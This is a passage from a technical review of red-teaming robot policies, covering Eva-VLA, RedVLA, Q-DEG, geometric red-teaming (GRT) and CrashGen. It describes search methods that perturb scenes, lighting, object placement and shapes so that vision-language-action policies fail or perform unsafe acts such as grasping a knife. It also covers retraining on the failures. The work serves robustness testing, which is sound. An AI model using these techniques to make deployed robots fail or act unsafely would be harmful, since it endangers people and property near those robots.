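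Reliable policies cause a different problem because candidates often get the same score. If a policy fails 2% of the time everywhere near the starting point, there is a 62% chance that all 24 rollouts in a generation of six candidates succeed, which makes the ranking of the candidates arbitrary. When scores are flat, Hansen advises stopping the run and reconsidering what the search measures.

More rollouts per candidate make the ranking more reliable but leave fewer generations within a fixed budget. A search with $B$ rollouts in total and $k$ rollouts for each of $\lambda$ candidates runs for $B/(k\lambda)$ generations. With 3,200 rollouts and eight candidates, that is 100 generations at $k = 4$ and 25 at $k = 16$. In *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies*, Wang and Lu (2026) argue for keeping the generations rather than adding rollouts per candidate. The candidates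 that matter most are those near the cut-off for selection, and their true scores usually differ very little. Ranking them reliably takes many rollouts, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the rollouts.

Their method therefore evaluates every candidate once and repeats only a few. It gives each candidate the average weight it would receive over many plausible rankings, so a borderline candidate receives partial weight. This improved results on noisy test functions, policy training and hyperparameter tuning when misranking was frequent. *CMA-ES with Adaptive Reevaluation for Multiplicative Noise* (2024) reviews other variants of CMA-ES, which repeat evaluations, enlarge the population, or lower the learning rates so that one misleading generation does less harm.

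### Eva-VLA: turned objects, a lamp and a picture on the table

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, get around the flat score by measuring more than success and failure. Their framework, which they revised in March 2026, runs a separate search for each of three kinds of change:

- Rotation: three angles (yaw, pitch and roll) turn important objects in the scene. Any orientation is allowed, to cover cases such as a knocked-over cup.
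- Illumination: four numbers describe a light, namely the position $(x, y)$ of its centre, its radius $\sigma$ and its intensity $I$. The brightness at a point $z$ is $I \exp\left(-\|z-(x,y)\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)$.
- Patch: an everyday picture, such as a barcode or a QR code, lies on the table, and two numbers give its position. The picture itself stays the same.

The score for a rollout of $N$ steps is

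$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\left(A^i_{\text{clean}}, A^i_{\text{adv}}\right) + \lambda\,\mathbb{I}_{\text{fail}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a large constant, not the number of candidates, and $\mathbb{I}_{\text{fail}}$ equals 1 if the rollout fails. The sum compares each action with the action the policy took at the same step in the unmodified scene. It lies between $-N$ and $N$, so if $\lambda$ exceeds $2N$, every failed rollout ranks above every successful one. Among the successful rollouts, those whose actions changed most rank highest, which guides the CMA-ES search even when no rollout fails.

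This score works better for lighting changes and patches than for object rotations. Changing a lamp doesn't move the bowl, so a change in the arm's motion suggests that the light has disturbed the policy. But rotating a mug should change the arm's motion even under a good policy.

CMA-ES ran for up to 50 generations of ten candidates, with adapted learning rates and early stopping. The targets were OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 and UniVLA, a policy that learns partly from videos without recorded actions. The tests covered the four usual LIBERO suites: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, which has longer tasks. The random condition drew its parameters from the same starting ranges without optimisation. The table gives failure rates averaged over the four suites.

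| Policy | Nominal | Rotation: random / optimised | Light: random / optimised | Patch: random / optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56% / 83% | 38% / 63% | 33% / 71% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42% / 68% | 26% / 48% | 21% / 56% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5% / 88% | 12.5% / 34.5% | 14.3% / 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 4.0% | 35% / 86% | 5% / 12% | 12% / 46% |

Small differences in these figures mean little. On LIBERO-Spatial, for instance, UniVLA failed less often under random light (5%) than under nominal conditions (11%). The gap between random and optimised conditions is usually much larger. On the same suite, π0.5 failed 2% of the time under nominal conditions, 18% under random rotation and 98% under optimised rotation. When Liu, Ruan and colleagues widened the optimised distribution tenfold, the rate fell to 18%, the same as under random rotation. The worst orientations therefore occupy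 a small part of the search space, so random rotation would rarely find them.

It is less clear that a robot could do the task in those orientations, because the framework has no feasibility check and a bowl lying upside down may leave the gripper nothing to hold. The 18% failure rate under random rotation shows that π0.5 can do the task in most orientations, but it doesn't show whether the task is possible in the ones the optimiser picked. Some of the 86% may come from impossible scenes. This is less of a problem for the light and patch results, because the objects stay in place and the limits on the light exclude complete over- and underexposure.

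Liu, Ruan and colleagues also trained π0.5 on scenes from the searches. Its failure rate under optimised conditions fell from 85.8% to 56.8% for rotation, from 45.5% to 24.3% for patches and from 12.3% to 6.3% for light. Its failure rate under nominal conditions rose from 4% to 5%. They also set up three "put A into B" tasks on a physical AgileX Piper arm and observed failures under all three kinds of change, often with jerky or oscillating motion. The main text illustrates these failures but gives no rates, so the hardware test shows only that such failures can happen outside the simulator.

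### Which changes matter, and what real cameras do to light

π0.5's low failure rate under the worst light agrees with another simulation study. The policies in *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose robot policies, succeeded 90% to 100% of the time under changed shadows, colour temperatures and 500-fold changes in intensity. They were much more sensitive to the wrist camera, which had to stay close to its usual pose for most successes. Shifts of the external camera did less damage. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT did badly under Eva-VLA's optimised light, however, so robustness to light is a property of particular policies.

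Simulated lighting changes can also be harsher than real ones. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) describes 80 rollouts of four policies, including π0.5, on a low-cost SO-101 arm, half at the light level of the training recordings and half at about one eleventh of it. The two USB cameras compensated so well that the images were barely darker. A simulator that darkens the image directly would therefore test a condition these policies never faced. However, such cameras cannot remove a hard shadow across the bowl, so the result applies more to dim rooms than to badly placed lamps.

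### Putting an obstacle where the arm will go

*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches without a general optimiser. It adds one object to a LIBERO scene and looks for unsafe acts, such as grasping a knife or knocking over a cup. It first records the gripper's path in the unmodified scene, then places the object in a region where the gripper passes or grasps. If the unsafe act does not occur, it moves the object one centimetre towards the point where the gripper came closest to it, or where the gripper closed, and tries again. The object's orientation stays fixed, and a validity check rejects positions where objects would overlap.

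Within ten such iterations, the search triggered the unsafe act in 95.5% of cases for π0.5 and 64.9% for OpenVLA. π0.5 still completed its task in 62.1% of episodes, so more than half of its episodes must have included both an unsafe act and a completed task. An ordinary success rate would count those episodes simply as successes. The stronger policies caused more accidents, probably in part because they reach the busy area of the table more reliably.

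The 95.5% figure overstates the danger of any single scene because the search stops as soon as the unsafe act occurs. When Zhang and colleagues ran π0.5 again in the finished scenes, the act occurred in 59.3% of single trials. The initial placement accounted for nearly all of that rate, since the act had already occurred in 57.0% of trials before the scenes were optimised against a particular policy. On physical Franka arms running π0 and π0.5, with a knife on the target object or cups along the path, the unsafe acts occurred in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task.

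### From one worst case to a collection

A hundred failure scenes with the bowl in nearly the same place amount to one finding for someone repairing a policy. Quality-diversity algorithms address this by searching for many good solutions that differ from one another. They divide the space of possible solutions into cells by some measured property and keep good solutions for each cell. The grid of cells and its contents are called the archive.

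One way to combine an archive with CMA-ES is to score each candidate by how much it improves on the best earlier candidate in its cell. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2022), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, point out that this makes the search leave good regions too early. If five candidates in a row land in the same cell with a score of 100, their improvements are 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Their algorithm, CMA-MAE, instead measures improvement over a threshold that rises gradually. If the threshold moves halfway to the new score each time, the improvements are 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, so the search stays in the region for a while before leaving.

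Q-DEG (Quality Diversity for Diverse Environment Generation), a method from Zhao and colleagues, uses CMA-MAE to search for varied scenes in which a VLA policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The method then trains the policy on its own successes in those scenes.

### How Q-DEG proposes and repairs a scene

Q-DEG's search space has 25 dimensions. Six set the camera's position and orientation, which is enough for only one camera, so the search cannot move the overview and wrist cameras independently. The position of the light, the colour of the table and the colour of reflections take three dimensions each. The other ten are the $x$ and $y$ coordinates of up to five objects. CMA-ES starts at the default scene with a standard deviation of 0.02 in every dimension and samples eight scenes at a time.

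When a proposal makes the instruction false, a mixed-integer quadratic program, an optimisation problem that can include either-or conditions, finds the valid scene with the smallest sum of squared changes from the proposal. Suppose the bowl has to be next to the plate, defined as at most 10 centimetres away, and a proposal puts them 16 centimetres apart. Moving only the bowl by 6 centimetres gives a sum of $6^2 = 36$, while moving both by 3 centimetres gives $3^2 + 3^2 = 18$, so the program moves both.

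The policy runs in the repaired scene, but CMA-ES updates its search distribution using the original proposal, after subtracting the squared size of the repair from the proposal's score. Hansen recommends this in general, because updating on repaired points violates the algorithm's assumptions and can make the step size explode or collapse. The penalty also steers the search away from invalid layouts.

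### How Q-DEG scores a scene

The policy attempts the task four times in each scene. The scene's score is the share of attempts that fail, except that a scene where all four fail scores zero, so the highest possible score is 0.75. This exception screens out impossible scenes and ensures that every scene with a positive score provides at least one successful attempt for training.

It also changes what the search looks for. If the true failure rate in a scene is $p$, all four attempts fail with probability $p^4$, so the expected score is

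$$\mathbb{E}[\hat P^{\text{fail}}] = p - p^4.$$

The expected score is highest when the policy's failure rate $p$ is $(1/4)^{1/3} \approx 0.63$. A scene where the policy fails 90% of the time has an expected score of 0.24, about the same as one where it fails 25% of the time, so Q-DEG searches for scenes of medium difficulty.

### The archive of internal activations

For the archive, Zhao and colleagues measure how much two scenes differ by comparing the policy's activations, the numbers in its last hidden layer before the actions, at the start of the rollout. They call these activations the policy's "first impression" of the scene. Two scenes that produce similar activations will probably lead to similar behaviour. Comparing the scene settings would be a poor choice because a policy may ignore some of them, such as the colour of the table. Q-DEG has to read the activations from inside the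 policy, so it is not a pure black-box search, although it needs no gradients.

The activation vectors have between 1,024 and 4,096 entries, far too many for a grid. For each task, Q-DEG therefore samples 32 scenes near the default one and uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the activations vary most. These directions account for about half of the variation, and a 100-by-100 grid covers the plane they define. π0.5 generates actions from random noise, which would move the same scene to a different cell each time, so Q-DEG replaces the noise with zeros, but only when placing scenes in the archive.

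Every cell has a threshold $t$ that starts at zero. A scene with score $\hat P^{\text{fail}}$ earns $\hat P^{\text{fail}} - t$, minus the penalty for any repair, and the threshold then becomes

$$t \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha\max(\hat P^{\text{fail}}, t), \qquad \alpha = 0.1.$$

If the policy fails in three of four attempts on the first scene in a cell, that scene earns 0.75. The cell's threshold then rises to 0.075, so a second scene with the same failure rate earns 0.675 and a third about 0.61. After ten such scenes, the next earns 0.26. A scene in an untouched cell earns 0.25 with only one failure in four attempts, so by then there is little advantage in continuing to search the first cell.

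When no scene in a batch has a positive score, the search restarts. It picks an occupied cell at random and centres a new Gaussian on the scene with the highest failure score in that cell.

### What the searches found in 3,200 rollouts

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with two other methods on LIBERO-Spatial. Random sampling draws scenes from a fixed Gaussian around the default scene. Plain CMA-ES maximises the failure rate without an archive. All three use the same 25 dimensions and the same repair step, and each gets 3,200 rollouts per policy, enough for 800 scenes with four rollouts each. A scene counts as usable if at least one rollout fails and at least one succeeds.

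Each method found hundreds of usable scenes. Some qualify by luck, since even at π0.5's nominal failure rate, four rollouts include a failure 6% of the time. Random sampling caused few failures in the two stronger policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. Against π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT, plain CMA-ES found about as many usable scenes as Q-DEG, but its scenes clustered around a few configurations. Q-DEG's scenes were more varied for all three policies, as measured by DINOv2, an image model not used in the search. Against π0.5, Q-DEG also found more usable scenes.

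A fourth method drew every parameter uniformly from its whole valid range. Over three runs, it produced on average 0 usable scenes for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5, again out of 800. Nearly all the other scenes were too hard. A uniform draw moves the objects, camera and light all at once, usually by a lot, and the weaker policies then fail every time. The usable scenes lie between these extreme scenes and those near the default, where a strong policy fails too rarely. Their distance from the default depends on the policy, and an adaptive search can find it without a tester setting it by hand.

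### Why diversity helped most against π0.5

A method that searches for variety as well as failures can find more failures than one that searches only for failures. Zhao and colleagues explain this by "stepping stones", scenes that cause no failure themselves but lie close to a failure region that the search would not reach from the default scene.

The flat score described earlier makes this plausible. At π0.5's nominal failure rate of 1.6%, all 32 rollouts in a batch of eight scenes succeed about 60% of the time. Plain CMA-ES then has no score differences by which to rank the scenes. If it does find a failure region, it settles there and misses any separate ones. When a batch produces no failures, Q-DEG restarts from a different archived scene, so it samples around many starting points. Its rising thresholds also push it out of regions it has already exploited. π0-FAST fails readily close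 to the default scene, so a search against it needs neither mechanism, and plain CMA-ES found just as many usable scenes.

The experiment does not separate the effect of the restarts from that of the thresholds, but the restarts probably matter more. Fontaine and Nikolaidis proved that CMA-MAE spreads out where the score is flat, provided the thresholds start below that score. In Q-DEG, the score and the starting thresholds are both zero when nothing fails, so the thresholds stay at zero and do not make the search spread out. The grid also has 10,000 cells for at most 800 scenes, and a threshold affects the search only when several scenes land in the same cell.

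Plain CMA-ES was also run with only eight candidates per generation. Hansen's default for 25 parameters is 13, and he advises against using fewer. With eight candidates and his default learning rates, the covariance matrix needs roughly 180 generations to adapt, but 3,200 rollouts allow only 100, even if they all go to one task. Both methods must therefore have relied mostly on moving the centre and changing the step size. A larger budget could either narrow or widen Q-DEG's lead.

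### Training the policies on their own successes

For retraining, Zhao and colleagues kept the shortest successful rollout from each usable scene. They added 10% of the policy's original training data to limit forgetting, and trained for 10,000 steps with LoRA, a technique that adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. They did the same with the scenes from random sampling and from plain CMA-ES. They held out a fifth of each method's scenes for testing and ran four new trials in each held-out scene.

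The next table shows success rates before and after retraining on Q-DEG's scenes. Each policy has its own test scenes, so the table can't be used to rank the policies.

| Test scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default LIBERO-Spatial | 96.8% → 89.6% | 96.2% → 93.8% | 98.4% → 95.6% |
| From random sampling | 29.2% → 48.7% | 56.3% → 78.1% | 77.4% → 88.1% |
| From plain CMA-ES | 27.9% → 29.8% | 45.8% → 75.8% | 55.0% → 58.0% |
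| From Q-DEG | 54.8% → 56.1% | 47.2% → 69.1% | 38.0% → 81.8% |

The original policies succeed in at least 96% of default rollouts but in only 28% to 77% of rollouts in the altered scenes. Retraining raises the success rate on every altered set, by as much as 43.8 percentage points for π0.5 on Q-DEG's scenes. For π0-FAST, two of the three gains are below two points.

All three policies got worse on the default tasks after retraining. π0-FAST's failure rate on them rose from 3.2% to 10.4%. The retrained π0.5 would still succeed more often overall than the original if more than about 6% of its rollouts had scenes like Q-DEG's and the rest had default scenes. For π0-FAST, that share would have to exceed about 85%, so a user of that policy would usually do better to keep the original.

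Only part of π0.5's large gain comes from Q-DEG's data. Q-DEG's test scenes are ones where the original policy was prone to fail, so any altered version has an advantage over it. The success rate on these scenes was 38.0% before retraining, 61.8% after retraining on successes from random sampling, and 71.7% after retraining on successes from the uniform draws. Retraining on Q-DEG's data gave 81.8%, about ten percentage points more than the best simple alternative.

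Averaged over the four test sets, Q-DEG's data still gave the best result for every policy. For π0.5, the margin over plain CMA-ES was small (80.9% against 79.1%), and training on plain CMA-ES's data gave the better result on scenes from that search (69.2% against 58.0%). For OpenVLA-OFT, Q-DEG's margin over the next best method was nine percentage points. Training on narrow data could make a policy much worse. After training on plain CMA-ES's scenes, π0-FAST fell from 54.8% to 36.9% on Q-DEG's scenes, and it also did slightly worse on other scenes from plain CMA-ES.

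### The test on a physical arm

Zhao and colleagues used a Kinova JACO arm to test whether the retraining helps outside the simulator. The arm had two tasks, reaching for the bowl at the centre of the table and reaching for the bowl next to the plate. They built simulated copies of both tasks and trained π0.5 on 40 simulated demonstrations of each. Each search had 832 simulated rollouts to find scenes for retraining. The comparison policy received the same amount of extra training on the original demonstrations, so a difference could not come from training time alone.

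Each version had 20 trials per task on the real arm. The experimenters alternated between policies so that changes in conditions such as daylight would affect both. A trial succeeded if the gripper ended up around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes. The robot did not have to lift the bowl, so the test measures whether the policy finds the object.

The version retrained with Q-DEG did best. The other versions often sent the gripper to the same wrong place. In the second task, the original policy tended to reach for an empty spot to the upper right of the bowl, and the version trained on plain CMA-ES's scenes tended to reach for one to the lower right. These repeated misses suggest that the versions had partly memorised positions from their training scenes. With 20 trials, only large differences in the success counts are convincing. If one version succeeds 10 times, another has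 to succeed at least 17 times for the difference to be significant at the 5% level (Fisher's exact test).

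## Searching object shapes and testing the results on physical robots

The searches in LIBERO scenes move, turn and relight objects but don't change their shapes. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, GRT, that searches over shapes. GRT starts from a 3D model of an object that a policy usually handles well. It bends the model a little, runs the policy on the result in a simulator, and repeats this to find the shape on which the policy does worst. The team then 3D-printed four of the shapes and tested them with robot arms.

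The target policies are smaller and more specialised than VLAs, and none of them follows written instructions. Contact-GraspNet takes a point cloud, a set of 3D points measured by depth cameras, and proposes a ranked list of gripper poses. Two other policies push a plug into a socket, one using a point cloud and the other using only 24 numbers that describe the positions of the arm and the target. The last policy opens drawers and also receives only numbers.

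### Bending a mesh without breaking it

The simulator stores an object as a mesh, a surface of triangles that meet at shared corners (vertices). Pulling one vertex outwards would only produce a spike, so GRT moves a set of vertices, called handle points, and keeps another set, called anchor points, fixed. On a USB plug, for example, anchor points cover the connector head so that it still fits the socket, while the rest of the plug can change shape.

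Each triangle has a 3×3 matrix, its Jacobian, that describes how the triangle stretches, shears or turns. Given a set $J$ of such matrices, GRT computes the new vertex positions as

$$V^* = \arg\min_V \left\|LV - \nabla^{\mathsf T} W J\right\|^2 + \lambda\left\|K_a V - T_a\right\|^2.$$

The first term is small when the triangles of the new surface match the matrices in $J$ as closely as a connected surface allows. The fixed matrices $L$ (the Laplacian), $\nabla$ (the gradient on each triangle) and $W$ (a weighting of the triangles) come from the original mesh. In the second term, $K_a$ selects the anchors, $T_a$ contains their positions, and $\lambda$ sets how strictly they must stay there.

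Gradient descent then adjusts $J$ to reduce $\|K_h V^* - T_h\|^2$, the squared distance between the handles and their targets $T_h$. Because the handles move only through $J$ and neighbouring triangles share vertices, pulling on the rim of a bowl also moves the surrounding surface.

This procedure comes from APAP, a mesh-editing method with a further stage that uses an image generator to make the edited object look natural. Goel and colleagues skipped that stage, cutting the time per shape from ten minutes to 22 seconds. At ten minutes each, the 100 shapes in a single search would take almost 17 hours. The extra stage also distorted the USB plug's connector head, which, even with the anchors, ended up more than 60 times as far from its original shape as it did without the stage, probably because the image generator had seen few such plugs in training.

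### Who picks the handles

Picking handles manually takes time, and a person may overlook weak spots. GRT can use a vision-language model (GPT-4o) to pick them instead. A program marks up to 25 well-spread points on the object and draws it from four sides with the points numbered. GPT-4o receives the picture and the coordinates, then proposes groups of points and the change each group would allow. For a bowl, it proposed one group for widening or narrowing the rim, another for altering the side profile, and a third for changing the height or depth.

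A second prompt instructs GPT-4o to choose among its own proposals, based first on whether similar objects exist in the real world and then on whether the handles offer a good way to make a grasping policy fail. GPT-4o sometimes chose badly for manufactured parts such as USB connectors, so GRT also lets the user pick the handles.

### A search that moves half the handles at a time

Each handle can move in three directions, so 24 numbers describe a shape with eight handles. GRT keeps ten candidate shapes. In each round, it picks half of each candidate's handles at random, adds small Gaussian noise to their positions and runs the policy on the new shapes. It then copies the shapes with the lowest success rates to fill the next round. The search tries 100 shapes over ten rounds, which takes between half an hour and four hours on one graphics card.

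Suppose the search changes a bowl's shape by shifting eight handles around its rim, and a slight flattening on one side already makes the gripper slip. Shifting all eight at once would often undo the flattening, while shifting only four keeps more of it as the search tries changes elsewhere. Unlike CMA-ES, the method does not learn which handles should move together.

GRT's scores are much less noisy than those from searches that run a VLA four times per scene. Goel and colleagues tested each shape with 64 grasps, 128 insertions or 4,096 drawer openings, run in parallel in the Isaac Gym simulator. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points with 64 attempts and 25 points with four. GRT therefore ranks its candidates fairly reliably, but it uses up to 6,400 simulated grasps per object.

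### CrashShapes and the limit on movement

Goel and colleagues call a deformed object a CrashShape if it makes the policy fail catastrophically, meaning that the success rate falls to half its original value or less. They summarise a search by its final drop,

$$\Delta_{\text{final}} = \max_{\theta} \frac{S_0 - S_\theta}{S_0},$$

where $S_0$ is the success rate on the original object and $S_\theta$ the rate on the shape with handle displacements $\theta$. This is the drop for the worst shape tried, so chance inflates it somewhat. It is also a relative drop. A fall from 80% to 20% and a fall from 28% to 7% both count as 75%, and the grasping test included every object that Contact-GraspNet held on to in at least 25% of trials.

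A variant of the search limits how far the handles may move. For $M$ handles with displacements $d_i$, it requires

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\|d_i\| \le \tau.$$

If the average displacement in a proposal exceeds the limit $\tau$, GRT shrinks all the displacements by the same factor. With a limit of 2 millimetres, a proposal that moves three handles by 1, 3 and 8 millimetres has an average of 4, so each movement is halved. One handle still moves by 4 millimetres, twice the limit. Goel and colleagues call this average the "Smoothness Score", although it measures distance. They don't state the value of $\tau$ in the text, so it is hard to tell how small the permitted changes were.

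### How far performance fell in simulation

The grasping results below are averages over 22 household objects from the YCB set, a standard collection in robotics. The last column shows results with GPT-4o's handles for grasping and manual handles for the other policies.

| Policy | Drop, GPT-4o's handles | Drop, manual handles | Drop with movement limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping (Contact-GraspNet) | 76.3% | 63.4% | 58.3% |
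| Drawer opening | 61.9% | 98.9% | 44.7% |
| Insertion, positions only | 67.4% | 74.0% | 60.9% |
| Insertion, point cloud | 77.7% | 71.7% | 43.4% |

For drawers, the score is how far the drawer has moved by the end of the attempt, up to 39 centimetres, so the 98.9% drop means the drawer stayed almost shut. A grasp counts as a success only if the gripper lifts the object and shakes it 10 centimetres to the side and back without letting it slip.

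Neither people nor GPT-4o chose the better handles in every case. Goel and colleagues suggest that people are good at finding mechanically important surfaces, which hurts a policy without visual input, while GPT-4o picks visually prominent features, which disrupts the point-cloud policy. The insertion results fit this explanation, but they may rest on very few objects. In every drawer and insertion result, the number of rounds the search needed to halve performance is a whole number, as one would expect from a single run rather than an average.

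With the movement limit, the policies' performance on drawers and point-cloud insertion drops by more than 40% but less than 50%, so on average these searches did not reach the threshold for a CrashShape.

### Random deformation does most of the damage

GRT's search improves on random deformation, but random deformation is already quite destructive. Goel and colleagues compared the two on the same 22 objects:

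| Handles | Random deformation | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by GPT-4o | 65.1% | 76.3% |
| Chosen at random from the marked points | 63.3% | 68.4% |

If Contact-GraspNet originally grasps an object 80% of the time, a 65.1% drop lowers its success rate to 28%, and a 76.3% drop lowers it to 19%. The search adds 11 percentage points to the relative drop with GPT-4o's handles and 5 with random ones. Choosing handles with GPT-4o instead of at random adds 8 points with the search and 2 without it. Using all the marked points as handles gave a 71.4% drop but distorted the shapes much more. The comparison has no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences may be noise.

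Random deformation does so well partly because Contact-GraspNet is not very reliable on ordinary objects either. Unni Krishnan, Rengarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Persistent Failures in Point-Cloud Grasping Policies using Human Demonstrations*, tested it in simulation on 24 types of household object. Its top-ranked grasp lifted the object in 55% of trials with the object lying flat and 50% with it tilted. A tester doesn't need a clever search to make such a policy fail more often, as was also true of π0-FAST in the LIBERO searches.

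### Printed plugs, a bottle and a screwdriver

For the insertion test, Goel and colleagues printed the original USB plug and two CrashShapes, CS-1 and CS-2, in plastic. They used the policy that receives only positions, which had been trained on a simulated Franka arm. The physical test used an xArm 6, so they rescaled the policy's movements for that arm. The plug's starting position varied between trials. For the grasping test, a Franka arm ran Contact-GraspNet on a mustard bottle and a screwdriver, each in its original shape and as one CrashShape. The object's position and rotation on the table were random in each trial. According to the project page for *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, the arm executed the network's highest-confidence grasp.

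The counts below follow from the published percentages and trial numbers, and the brackets hold 95% Wilson intervals.

| Object | Original shape | CrashShape |
|---|---|---|
| Plug, CS-1 | 36 of 40, 90% (77% to 96%) | 9 of 40, 22.5% (12% to 38%) |
| Plug, CS-2 | same 40 trials | 22 of 40, 55% (40% to 69%) |
| Mustard bottle | 16 of 20, 80% (58% to 92%) | 6 of 20, 30% (15% to 52%) |
| Screwdriver | 18 of 20, 90% (70% to 97%) | 7 of 20, 35% (18% to 57%) |

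All four drops are statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p below 0.004 for each), but their sizes are much less certain. Combining the two Wilson intervals by Newcombe's method gives a drop of 19 to 70 percentage points for the bottle and 16 to 51 points for CS-2. On the physical arm, CS-2 does not meet the definition of a CrashShape, since 55% is more than half of 90%.

The simulated success rates, 25% for CS-1 and 45% for CS-2, predicted the physical plug results well. CS-1 seems to be the worst shape that the search with manual handles found, because a fall from 96% to 25% is a relative drop of 74%, which matches the earlier table. The physical trials were new, so choosing the worst shape could not bias them, and their success rate was just as low.

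These tests show that four particular shapes cause failures outside the simulator, but they are weak evidence of what share of all CrashShapes would do so. If only half of all CrashShapes caused failures on real robots, four picked at random would still all do so one time in sixteen. The four were not picked at random, and two of them are versions of the same plug. The shapes also had to be printable. Several CrashShapes had holes or thin surfaces that caused problems in the printing software, so the team broke the meshes into convex pieces, as it had done for the simulator.

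A plug with a random deformation of the same size would have been a useful control. The simulations suggest that random deformation accounts for most of the drop in grasping performance, and insertion tolerates only small errors. The hardware results support the simulator's prediction that the shapes cause failures, but without this control they don't show that the search found shapes that are worse for the physical robot than random ones.

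### Retraining on the shapes

Goel and colleagues then trained the insertion policies further in simulation, a step they call blue-teaming. They trained one copy of the positions-only policy on CS-1 and another on CS-2, and they trained the point-cloud policy on five of its own CrashShapes at once. Each training run also included the original plug. The table shows simulated success rates.

| Training shapes | On the CrashShapes | On the original plug |
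|---|---|---|
| CS-1 | 25.0% → 87.8% | 96% → 87.5% |
| CS-2 | 45.0% → 93.8% | 96% → 96.0% |
| Five point-cloud CrashShapes | 31.3% → 81.3% | 86% → 87.3% |

Two of the three policies maintained their performance on the original plug, but the failure rate of the one trained on CS-1 rose from 4% to 12.5%. The paper nevertheless describes performance on that plug as preserved.

On the physical arm, the copy trained on CS-1 succeeded in 36 of 40 trials with that plug, up from 9, without training on real data. The copy trained on CS-2 succeeded in 33 of 40, up from 22. With the original plug, the two copies succeeded 34 and 38 times, compared with 36 before retraining. Forty trials are too few to detect a loss as small as the one in simulation.

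The experiment tested each retrained policy on the shapes it had trained on. It didn't include unfamiliar CrashShapes or a new search against the retrained policies, so a robot that has practised with one odd plug may still fail with another.

Unni Krishnan and colleagues did hold out cases when they retrained a grasping policy, but they searched for difficult combinations of object and pose instead of new shapes. They started with a policy that imitates Contact-GraspNet and improved it by reinforcement learning, which raised success on unfamiliar objects lying flat from 59% to 83%. A person in a virtual-reality headset then showed where to grasp in cases that the policy kept failing. With 58 such demonstrations, success rose from 24% to 45% on the demonstrated cases and from 23% to 34% on similar cases that the person never saw (the 95% interval for the second gain is 4.5 to 16.2 percentage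 points). Most of the unseen cases had a demonstrated object in a different pose, so the gain carried over to new poses. Success on entirely different objects stayed about the same.

### CrashGen: generating failing shapes without a new search

GRT takes half an hour to four hours per object, so running it on 1,000 objects would take one graphics card between three weeks and five and a half months. The master's thesis *Red and Blue Teaming for Robust Manipulation Under Geometric Robustness* (Goel, 2026) therefore trains a generator called CrashGen on the results of earlier GRT searches. CrashGen is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an output step by step. It takes the point cloud of a new object and outputs handle movements that will probably cause failures. The mesh deformation described above turns these movements into a shape.

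CrashGen generates a shape in seconds, and in simulation it produced failing variants for more than 80% of objects it had not seen in training. Users still have to run the policy on each variant to find out whether it fails, but this takes one test per shape instead of a whole search. The generator also depends on which policy the original searches targeted. Once a policy has learned to handle its old weaknesses, CrashGen may keep proposing shapes that target them until it is retrained on the results of new searches.

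Goel used the generated shapes to retrain Contact-GraspNet. Compared with further training on the original meshes only, training on a mixture of original and generated shapes improved grasp success on unfamiliar objects by up to 21% in simulation and up to 30% on a physical robot. The mixture may have helped because the generated shapes make the policy fail, because they add variety, or both. Variety alone can improve a grasping policy, as *Fishbone* (2026) found with a tool that bends, twists and rescales objects without looking for failures. The tool produced 500 variants per object, and further training on them made DexGraspNet 2.0, a policy for a robot hand with fingers, better at grasping unfamiliar objects. Training Contact-GraspNet on an equal number of randomly deformed shapes would show how much the failures contribute.

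### Whether a deformed object is a fair test

A failure on a deformed object counts more against a policy that can perceive the deformation. Contact-GraspNet receives a point cloud of the deformed bottle and can choose a grasp to suit it, so it is fair to criticise a bad choice. The drawer policy and the positions-only insertion policy receive no information about shape, so they cannot detect the change. Their failures show how much variation a learned movement tolerates, which is useful to know in a factory whose plugs vary slightly.

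In *AdvGrasp*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) start with a grasp that works and keep it fixed while they deform the object, so that gravity twists the object harder in the gripper and the fingers hold it less securely. They 3D-printed the original and deformed versions of two objects, weighted them with lead to one kilogram and applied the original grasp to each. The arm lifted the original versions and dropped the deformed ones, with one outcome reported for each. The robot could not change its grasp, whereas a policy that saw the new shape might have grasped it elsewhere.

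Their search also optimises formulas for grasp quality instead of running the grasp, and the formulas don't always match the outcome. In simulated tests with a two-finger gripper, 14 of the 20 deformed objects needed more force to lift than the originals, but six needed less. GRT avoids this problem because it scores every shape by what happens in the simulator.

A fair test must also be possible to pass. The two printed plugs meet this condition, since the retrained policies succeeded in more than 80% of trials with them. The bottle and the screwdriver meet it too, because the arm sometimes held on to them. There is no similar evidence for the shape that kept the drawer almost shut, so it may have a handle that no gripper could pull.

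Impossible cases can be common even after filtering. Unni Krishnan and colleagues started with 600 cases that their grasping policies had failed several times. When they retested each case six times, the gripper lifted the object every time in 120 cases and at most once in only 153. The person in the headset then worked through 82 of those 153 hard cases and judged 23 physically impossible. GRT runs at least 64 trials per shape, which makes it less likely that a run of bad luck will make a shape look harder than it is, but it doesn't check whether a person could still do the task.

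The plausibility of a shape is harder to judge. To keep shapes plausible, GRT relies on the smooth deformation, the anchors and GPT-4o's preference for objects with real counterparts. Goel and colleagues also measure how much more complex the surface becomes, using the entropy of its corner angles. With GPT-4o's handles, this entropy rose by 0.04 for grasping and by 1.5 for drawers. With manual handles, it rose by 0.05 for drawers. The measure can detect a crumpled surface, but a smooth bottle with an absurdly narrow waist could still score well. Asking people whether they would expect to find such a bottle in a shop would be a more direct check, though even a plausible shape may be rare in use.

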